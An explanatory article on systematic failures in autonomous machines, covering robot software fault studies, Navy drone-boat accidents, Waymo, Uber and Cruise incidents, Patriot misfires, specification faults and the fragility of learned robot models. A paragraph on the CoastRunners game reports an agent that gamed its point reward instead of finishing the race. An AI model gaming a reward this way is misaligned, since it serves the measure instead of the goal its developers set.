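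In *ROBUST* (2024), Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues classified 221 faults, and the resulting failures and repairs, from seven systems that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of tools for connecting the parts of a robot's software. They also rebuilt each defective version of the software so that other researchers could run it and study the faults directly. According to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), they found that a failure often involves several communicating components even when the repair changes only one file. An engineer who starts with the component that visibly failed may therefore not find the fault there.

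More recent collections cover newer kinds of robot. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) sorted 885 faults from 80 projects into 18 causes and 15 symptoms. *Robo-SWE* (Haratian, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) drew 236 automatically testable problems from 1,567 proposed code changes in public robotics projects. One AI model, GLM-5.3, solved 46.2% of them. Haratian and colleagues note that behaviour that depends on timing and hardware is hard to test, so such faults are probably under-represented in their collection.

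### The kinds that keep coming back

Numerical faults can be much simpler than the one at Dhahran. Wang and colleagues describe a PX4 case in which developers let a throttle value range from −1 to 1 when it should have ranged from 0 to 1. A fixed-wing drone that receives a negative thrust command will crash. In another case, the code calculated a new target velocity but did not check it against the drone's limits, and the drone flew away. Mistakes with units are similar. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another treated the numbers as newton-seconds, so the values were wrong by a factor of about 4.45 every time.

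Timing faults are harder to catch. Suppose one task on a drone updates the drone's position in two steps, first latitude and then longitude, while another task reads the position to steer. If the second task runs between the two steps, it gets the new latitude with the old longitude, and the drone steers using a position it was never in. The gap may last a few millionths of a second, so the drone could fly the same route for weeks without trouble.

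In 1997, the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander repeatedly restarted itself because an urgent task missed its deadline. A low-priority weather task could hold a resource that the urgent task needed, while other work kept the weather task from finishing. Engineers reproduced the problem on a duplicate computer on Earth and fixed it by changing a setting.

Wrong settings can make a machine fail even when it runs the same code as a machine that works. A drone holds its position with a control loop, which repeatedly measures how far the drone is from its target and corrects the difference. Three settings determine how strongly the loop responds to the current error, to past errors and to how fast the error is changing. *RouthSearch* (2025) describes settings that made a simulated ArduPilot drone circle endlessly in Brake mode, which is supposed to stop it as soon as possible. The code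 set a target speed of zero, but the drone never reached it because the control loop was badly adjusted. If an operator copies one settings file to a whole fleet, every drone gets the same problem.

A program can also go wrong because it keeps information from an earlier task. Suppose a drone measures its altitude from a stored launch point, and someone carries it to a site 30 metres higher without resetting that point. When the drone tries to fly 50 metres above the stored point, it will be only 20 metres above the ground. The 2025 study found that in Apollo and Autoware, repairs to how the software manages its state were most common for problems with parking and stopping, obstacles, and lane position. Restarting the machine often clears the old information, which can hide the fault. A Patriot crew that restarted its computer every morning might never have noticed the range gate moving.

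Parts of a machine that each work as their programmers intended can still fail together because they interpret the same data differently. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes a PX4 command in which one field is meant to switch on an exit condition, but the autopilot also reads it as a direction for the drone to face. Switching on the condition can therefore accidentally make the drone turn to a particular heading before it continues. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identified 364 faults in the way parts of ROS robots interact with each other or with their surroundings, and analysed 121 of them in detail. It found that splitting a robot's software into modules makes communication between the modules harder to configure and synchronise.

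Testing parts separately will not reveal a mismatch between them. Engineers need to run the whole system, which they often do in simulation first. *DriveFuzz* (2022) found 17 previously unknown faults in Autoware this way.

### The Navy's drone boats

Two accidents during US Navy tests off California in the summer of 2025 may have involved mismatched interfaces, but most public information about their causes comes from unnamed sources.

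The Navy has confirmed the main facts of the first accident. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine came on. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the support boat's operator, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that a preliminary investigation attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy did not answer questions about whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction, and it would not confirm the type of boat.

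Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in *Project Maven* (2026), excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). She identifies the boat as a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) running autonomy software from the defence company L3Harris. According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that unlocked the boat's autonomous mode. That mode required the boat to stay at least 80 metres from all other objects, but it was still tied to the boat towing it. The GARC sped up and slowed down, swung from side to side and capsized the towboat. It then turned back towards the towboat, for reasons Manson says are still unclear.

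L3Harris told Manson that the operator who caused the problem did not work for the company. That supports her account of a human mistake, but the system may also have been at fault. The boat accepted a command to release the lock while under tow, and the towboat's captain had no way to take control. If the other boats were set up the same way, the same command could have set off any of them. Manson writes that the boats later received a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their current mode.

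In the second accident, in July, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, another boat ran into it and jumped over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, which two of its sources verified, and reported that Saronic and BlackSea Technologies made the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) concluded from the boats' appearance that the stationary one was Saronic's Corsair and the moving one was BlackSea's GARC.

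The evidence for an interface fault comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the accidents. In a Reuters report carried by TRT World, this person attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Two other unnamed people said the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract but said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents, so they did not explain why the first boat stalled or why the second failed to avoid it.

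## How can a machine follow its specification and still fail?

A machine can follow its specification and still fail if a requirement is missing, wrong or in conflict with another. Engineers won't find the problem by checking the code against the specification, because the two agree. They have to compare the specification with what people need from the machine, which is harder because nobody writes those needs down in full.

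A specification for an autonomous machine can be faulty in at least four ways. It can contain conflicting goals (as with a Waymo robotaxi), leave out a situation (an Uber test car), prescribe a response that is usually safe but sometimes dangerous (a Cruise robotaxi), or define a category so broadly that it includes harmless things (a Patriot battery). None of these cases involves only one fault. Companies and armies seldom publish their specifications, so outsiders have to infer the faults from recall filings and accident investigations.

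### Two rules and a school bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo also designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In the autumn of 2025, these two rules conflicted. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could determine that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

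The feature for priority vehicles was already in the software and had not caused this behaviour before. The regression came with a version that Waymo released on 20 August 2025 and most cars received in mid-September. That version changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do, and as a result the software sometimes classified a car as being in a bus's way when the car should have stayed where it was.

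As an invented example, suppose a car's software assigns a penalty of 6 points to passing a stopped school bus, and a penalty of 10 points multiplied by *p* to staying put, where *p* is the probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. The car chooses the smaller penalty, so it passes the bus whenever *p* is greater than 0.6. If the old software typically estimates *p* at 0.3 beside a stopped bus, the car stays. If the new software estimates it at 0.7, the car goes, even though nobody has changed either penalty. Better predictions would keep the car stopped again, but the conflict would remain until someone changed the priorities. Waymo changed them, so its cars no longer rank moving out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus.

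Reviewers who read rules one at a time will miss conflicts between them. A specification with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs of rules and more than 1.3 million groups of three, and many conflicts will arise only in certain traffic conditions.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, passing near students getting off. NHTSA opened a federal evaluation of the cars' behaviour on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company installed an urgent fix between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which had carried the fault. It knew of 12 citations, issued between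 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that the updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district reported five more violations later that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district had documented 19 incidents by the time Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused to suspend its service.

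The five November violations don't prove that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have had the old software. But the unfinished installation cannot explain the violations that continued into 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by late January.

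At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November fix could not have corrected the assistant's mistake. But Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could send a correctly stopped car past a bus, so the specification may still have been at fault.

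The Austin district's transport director also told School Transportation News that some Waymo cars did not stop at all before passing. The recall concerned cars that stopped or began to stop and then continued, so his description suggests another fault.

The investigations are still open. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB added an incident from 25 March to its inquiry. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*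 (2026), Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

Waymo also says its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, and Waymo accounts for a very small share of them. But a fair comparison requires knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus, and the public figures for Austin don't include that.

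### A pedestrian away from the crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

The car's software classified each object it detected and used the classification to predict where the object would go. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the rules. The software generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk, although it could predict her path from her movement if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its previous positions.

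| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

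Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown this. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but that did not directly produce these predictions, because it never classified her as a pedestrian. The missing goal was one sign of a wider omission, as the safety board found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

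The car had time to stop. Uber limited its automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, which it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. The software had therefore detected Herzberg about three and a half seconds before it had to start braking.

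By the time Uber's automated driving system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its specified braking limits. Uber had also specified a one-second pause before emergency braking, because it was worried about false alarms, and had ruled out maximum braking when this could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash, according to the NTSB's final report. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's oversight of its operators.

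It was foreseeable that people would cross there. The central reservation had brick paving that looked like a footpath, along with four signs telling pedestrians not to cross. In a 24-hour count that June, the city recorded 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. Uber later changed the software to keep using an object's tracking history. It told the board that, by its own estimate, the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact.

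The Patriot's designers made a similar omission. They assumed that a missile battery would run for only a few hours at a time, so the timing fault at Dhahran went undiscovered.

### When pulling over is the wrong thing to do

When something goes wrong, an autonomous machine needs a fallback state in which it can wait with little risk to anyone. Engineers who work on driverless cars call this a *minimal risk condition*. For a car, it often means pulling over to the side of the road, because stopping in a traffic lane may cause a collision.

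On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy working for Cruise's lawyers, analyzed the car's data and reported in January 2024 that the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, for which the prescribed response was to pull over. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

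The car's perception failed first, but its specification made that failure much more harmful by allowing the car to move after a collision when the software could not account for a person who had been in front of it a moment earlier. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their response to such collisions. Exponent's analysis is more reliable than Cruise's early statements, because Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that omitted the dragging.

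Telling a car never to move after a collision would not be safe everywhere either, because it might have stopped on a railway crossing, or in front of a fire engine, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut. Slowing down can also be inadequate. Waymo disclosed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane they could not cross and slow down without stopping. Whether a fallback is safe depends on the surroundings, so designers have to specify when it applies as well as what it does.

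### Too many things that look like a missile

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, examined the rules behind that classification. The Patriot classified objects by characteristics such as speed and flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types in use worldwide, and a friendly jet descending towards the battery could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

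Other safeguards failed too. The Tornado did not answer the battery's coded radio challenge, probably because its identification equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had little outside information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board found that the crew had followed the rules for firing in self-defence, but that those rules could not reliably stop them from shooting at a friendly aircraft. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing course would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

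Ten days later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 after classifying it as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the system's largely automatic operation and called for more human oversight.

A broad rule that is acceptable in one war can be dangerous in another where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber missiles, as they did in Iraq. If the computers had mistaken only one in 10,000 of the 41,000 sorties for a missile, crews would have seen about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so almost a third of the alarms would have been wrong. With the same error rate and nine attacks but only 100 sorties, a false alarm would have been very unlikely.

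With narrower criteria, though, the computer may reject a real missile that does not fit them. A list of missiles from around the world is a reasonable starting point for a weapon that may fight many different enemies, but using the whole list in Iraq was a mistake.

### A hazard without a malfunction

Car makers have a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when everything works as the designers intended. Published in 2022, it covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Hazards caused by malfunctions are covered by ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles.

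ISO 21448 traces these hazards to two types of *functional insufficiency*. The specification may be inadequate, as when Uber did not allow for people crossing between junctions. Or a component may not perform well enough, as when a camera cannot see through glare. Either weakness causes harm only when a *triggering condition* occurs, such as a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, which would include an operator watching television instead of the road.

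Engineers who follow the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They deal with known hazards by improving the design or by restricting where and when the car may drive. To find unknown hazards, they analyse the design, run simulations and drive on real roads. Each one they find becomes a known hazard, and they continue until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

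That argument is the weak point, because engineers can't count the scenarios they haven't thought of. They can only estimate the remaining risk from how often new hazards turn up during testing. Waymo's school-bus conflict appeared only after a software update, so a search finished in July 2025 would not have found it. Engineers therefore need to estimate the remaining risk again after each significant update.

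ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but its distinction between malfunctions and inadequate specifications is also useful for weapons. An investigator who looked only for a malfunction in the Patriot that shot down the Tornado would have missed that the system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad.

### How common are specification faults?

The best-known figures date from 1993, when Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Iowa State University, analysed 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of the safety-related errors in which the software did the wrong thing or lacked a function, 62% on Voyager and 79% on Galileo came from a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Simple coding mistakes were rare, partly because programmers had already found many of them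 before the late stage of testing that Lutz studied.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety, reviewed 34 accidents and other incidents involving industrial control systems in *Out of Control*, first published in 1995. It assigned each one to the stage at which its primary cause arose:

| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
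| Changes after the system entered service | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

The sample of 34 incidents is too small to support applying the 44% to all control systems, as people often do. Even if the incidents had been selected at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%, and the regulator instead chose them because they were instructive. It also assigned each incident to only one stage, whereas Waymo's school-bus fault would belong under both specification and later changes.

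Later research supports this but still doesn't give a rate for autonomous machines. In 2004, Lutz and Inés Carmen Mikulski reported on nearly 200 serious anomalies from spacecraft already in flight and found that operators were still discovering requirements that nobody had written down. In 2017, Daniel Méndez Fernández and colleagues published a survey of 228 companies in ten countries, 48% of which named incomplete or hidden requirements as one of their main problems. Most of those companies did not make robots, and the survey measured opinions. Pentagon officials have made similar complaints about the requirements for autonomous systems.

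The large studies of faults in public driving and drone software start from changes to code. Researchers usually cannot tell from these changes whether the original code violated its specification, because a repository seldom includes a full specification.

Three recent Waymo recalls show that specification faults remain a practical problem in a large modern fleet. The cars prioritized the wrong rule around school buses. They detected flooded lanes but might not stop for them. They also mishandled closed freeway lanes because of poor recognition, poor priorities or both. At least two of the three faults therefore concern how the car should respond to something it has already detected. Three recalls by one company cannot show how common such faults are.

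### Is "specification fault" only hindsight?

A sceptic might say that people apply the label "specification fault" only after an accident. Once a car has dragged someone, anyone can write the missing requirement that it must not drag people. By this reasoning, every failure would be a specification fault, because a sufficiently detailed specification would have forbidden it. The label would explain nothing, and people would use it to unfairly blame designers who could not have known.

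Blaming an accident on its specification is partly a matter of judgement. The Health and Safety Executive's reviewers knew how each incident had ended when they decided what had caused it, and other reviewers might have decided differently. The Uber crash involved a specification fault, an inattentive operator and a company that seldom checked on its operators. The purpose of an investigation partly determines which of these the investigators emphasise.

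But engineers found the errors Lutz studied through testing, mostly before launch. They compared what the software did with what the spacecraft needed, and found wrong or missing requirements without an accident to guide them. The label can therefore describe errors that people can find in advance.

The missing requirements in these cases could have been identified beforehand. In Waymo's case, the law already required drivers to stay stopped for a school bus. In Uber's, signs on the central reservation showed that people crossed there. For the Patriot, the Defense Science Board noted that poor identification of friendly aircraft had already shown up in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. It may have been harder to see before the war that the missile criteria were too broad, but they were written down, and anyone with access could have compared them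 with the flight path of a landing jet.

Cruise's case is the hardest of the four. Cruise estimated that a similar crash, in which a second car throws a pedestrian under a robotaxi, might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Few designers would have listed that scenario. But even without foreseeing it, they could have asked what the car should do after a collision if it had lost track of a person nearby, a situation in which human drivers learn to stop and look.

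Calling a failure a specification problem is least useful when investigators can't say what requirement the designers should have written, or how they could have known to write it. If a sensor reports an empty road when a person is standing there, adding "detect all pedestrians" to the specification restates the aim without showing how to achieve it. It is more useful to ask why the sensor missed the person.

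Regulators can reduce the role of hindsight by asking companies for specific answers before deployment. They could ask what a car will do when it has hit something it cannot identify, when a remote assistant contradicts its sensors, or when the law requires it to stay but another rule requires it to move. After an accident, investigators can compare the car's behaviour with the company's answer.

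## How do components trained on data repeat the same mistakes?

Components trained on data repeat the same mistakes because training sets their behaviour before the machines go into use, and every machine receives the same copy. To train a driving system to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post, engineers collect examples labelled with the right answers instead of writing rules, and an optimization program searches for settings that reproduce those answers.

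These settings, called *parameters*, are numbers inside the model, and a large robot model has billions of them. During training, the program runs the model on an example, measures the error with a penalty called the *loss*, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. Over *n* examples, it tries to minimize

average loss = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example *n*) / *n*

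After many rounds of training, engineers freeze the parameters and copy them to the whole fleet. If the model mistakes a child in a raincoat for a traffic cone, it will make the same mistake whenever it receives the same image, and usually on similar images. Some robot models add random numbers when selecting a movement, so they may fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. In those models, a systematic fault appears as a high failure rate under particular conditions.

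### What can go wrong in training

The training data may contain few or no examples of something the machine will encounter. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of eight pedestrian detectors, cites earlier findings that detectors miss children more often than adults, and people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin. Too few examples may be part of the reason, but children also appear smaller in images, so researchers have to compare pedestrians of similar apparent size before they attribute the difference to the training data.

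The data can also contain a misleading cue. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a robot arm on two sets of demonstrations, each with a different task and camera position. When they put the camera in the first position and instructed the arm to do the second task, it did the first task. The camera position had predicted the task perfectly during training, so the model could score well without using the instruction.

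Xing and colleagues measure how closely such a cue tracks the task on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly linked). For two equally large sets of demonstrations with no tasks or camera positions in common, the value is

4 / (4 + *C*)

where *C* is the total variety of tasks and camera positions within the two sets, measured in bits. With one task and one camera position in each set, *C* is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions in each set, every one of these four groups contributes 2 bits, so *C* is 8 and the link falls to one third. Adding demonstrations that both sets share can weaken it further.

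Even a model with good training data can fail when conditions change. In 2019, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues added artificial snow, fog, blur and other distortions to photographs, and found that standard object detectors fell to 30–60% of their original performance. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It adds that a weapon trained on varied landscapes can still do badly in most of them if engineers keep adjusting it to pass tests in one, such as temperate Europe.

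Finally, the loss may reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a detector estimates a 30% chance that a shape ahead is a person. If the loss penalizes a missed person and a false alarm equally, the detector does best by reporting a person only when the chance is above 50%, so it reports an empty road. If the loss penalizes a miss 99 times as heavily, the threshold falls to 1%, and the detector reports a person from the same data. The loss is part of a learned component's specification, and it can be wrong in the same way as the written rules in the previous section.

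In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points, not for finishing the race. The program drove in circles, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

### How 99% accuracy can hide a 90% error rate

Suppose engineers test a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, 100 of which show heavy snow. The detector is right on 99% of all the images but wrong on 90 of the 100 with snow.

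| Images | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| All others | 9,900 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

If the company then moves its cars to a city where 20% of the images show heavy snow, the same detector's accuracy falls to about 82%. Snow also affects many cars at once, so their failures will be strongly correlated.

A second detector that is wrong on 1.1% of images in any weather would have lower average accuracy than the first, but in winter most people would rather cross the road in front of a car that uses it. Training has the same bias as the test. If snow makes up 1% of the examples, it contributes little to the average loss unless the engineers give it more weight.

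Engineers can solve this by reporting results for snow separately, but they have to think of snow first and have enough snowy images. A random sample of 200 images has a 13% chance of containing none. Tests of real robots are often much smaller. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) write that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task. They themselves ran 2,331 trials on three tasks, varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera, because one average success rate doesn't show where a robot tends to fail.

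A real robot arm in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) had a hidden weakness of this sort. It placed a shuttlecock correctly in 30 of 50 trials, but in none of the ten trials with the objects in unfamiliar positions. After further training, it succeeded in seven out of ten. Ten trials is a small sample, though, and a robot that succeeds 25% of the time on average would fail all ten about 6% of the time.

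Breaking an average down once may not be enough to show where a model fails. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports that a robot model succeeded on 74.2% of simulated tasks with noisy camera images. But three types of noise were much harder than the rest, and at their highest severity the model succeeded on 44%, 39% and 47% of tasks.

### Robot arms under small changes

Most recent experiments on such faults use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, where the best now succeed more than 98% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where objects start, so a model can score well by memorizing movements.

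Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one thing at a time, including the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the layout of the objects. Their benchmark contains 10,030 altered tasks. The table shows success rates for three of the models they tested and for a newer one from *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed | Layout changed |
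|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 74.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 85.0% | 68.9% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.0% | 31.9% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 58.4% |

All four models complete nearly all the unchanged tasks, but each fails on a large share of them under at least one kind of change. ΔWAM largely solves the problem with the arm's starting pose but not the one with the camera. When Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes at once, it did worse than the effect of each change alone would suggest. An engineer who tests a car separately in fog and in low sun may therefore overestimate how well it will handle both together.

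Layout changes seem to reduce success more in LIBERO-PRO than in LIBERO-Plus. In LIBERO-PRO, moving the objects reduced success from over 90% to zero for π0 and OpenVLA, although a newer model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks. The results probably differ because LIBERO-Plus combines tasks that move the target with tasks that only add extra objects to the table. Several models handled the extra objects well.

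Some models in LIBERO-Plus seemed to ignore their instructions, so rewording them had little effect. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success rate barely changed in one of the four groups of tasks. When they named a different target in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the model tended to go for the original object. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters and saw nearly the same movement. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood.

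In each of these scenes, the model could guess the task from the picture. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes with several plausible tasks, so that a model has to use the instruction. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 62.8% of trials on the kinds of task it had trained on, but in only 26.4% of trials with unfamiliar categories of object. The tasks in the two groups differ, so some of the gap may reflect difficulty. But when π0.5 completed any task, it was the one it was instructed to do 87.6% of the time in the familiar group and 44.1% of the time with unfamiliar categories.

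These models learned from simulated demonstrations, which may make them more fragile than models trained in the real world. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) therefore used simulation to test models trained on real robot data. On two easy tasks, π0.5 succeeded in at least 90% of trials under each change of lighting, but in only 60% when the camera on the robot's wrist was moved. Across 120 harder tasks, vaguer instructions reduced its success rate from 28.0% to 15.3%. The camera result matters for fleets because moving a camera bracket in a new model year changes the camera's view on every machine of that model.

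These experiments show that a system can score well on a test that resembles its training data and still have a severe fault. They all involve robot arms, and they don't give failure rates for cars or weapons.

### Why engineers can't correct one line

Programmers could fix the Patriot's clock by changing how its code converted time. A learned component usually has no single line of code that engineers can change to correct a mistake. Its answer to one image depends on a very large number of parameters, which also affect its answers to other images. Engineers usually add or reweight training examples, change the loss or the model's design, and train again. They can also write a conventional check around the model, but they need to know when the model is likely to be wrong.

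Retraining can break behaviour that used to work. Suppose a retrained detector corrects 50 of the old version's 100 errors on the 10,000 test images but makes 30 new ones. Accuracy rises from 99% to 99.2%, but if all 30 new errors involve people in wheelchairs, the company has introduced a regression that the overall figure doesn't show. Training only on new examples can be particularly harmful because the model may lose what it learned from the old ones, so engineers normally train on both.

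More varied data can also make a model worse. Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions in a simulated training set from two to ten but gave each task its own position. The model could again use the camera's position to identify the task, and its success rate on new combinations of task and position fell to zero. The experiment compared separately trained models rather than updating a robot already in service, but a company that collects data for each new task at a different site could easily create the same pattern.

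By contrast, adding the right data can be very effective. In their experiment with a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third task, filmed from both camera positions. Success on the mismatched combinations rose from 20% to 75%, and the camera's position no longer determined which task the arm performed.

### Do models from different developers fail together?

An engineer could use one company's model to check another's if their mistakes were unrelated. The best measurements of whether they are related come from language models answering multiple-choice questions, not from robots.

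*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, tested on questions with up to ten answers, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their developers and designs differed.

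Shared training data could explain this, but so could the questions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, much as some inputs were harder for all the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case two models that both answer correctly will appear to make the same mistake. That would affect accurate models most. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same answer, so the key for that question may be wrong and should be checked.

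In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, which might indicate missing knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. This shows that a test's format can create correlations that have little to do with what the models know, though it doesn't contradict the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured.

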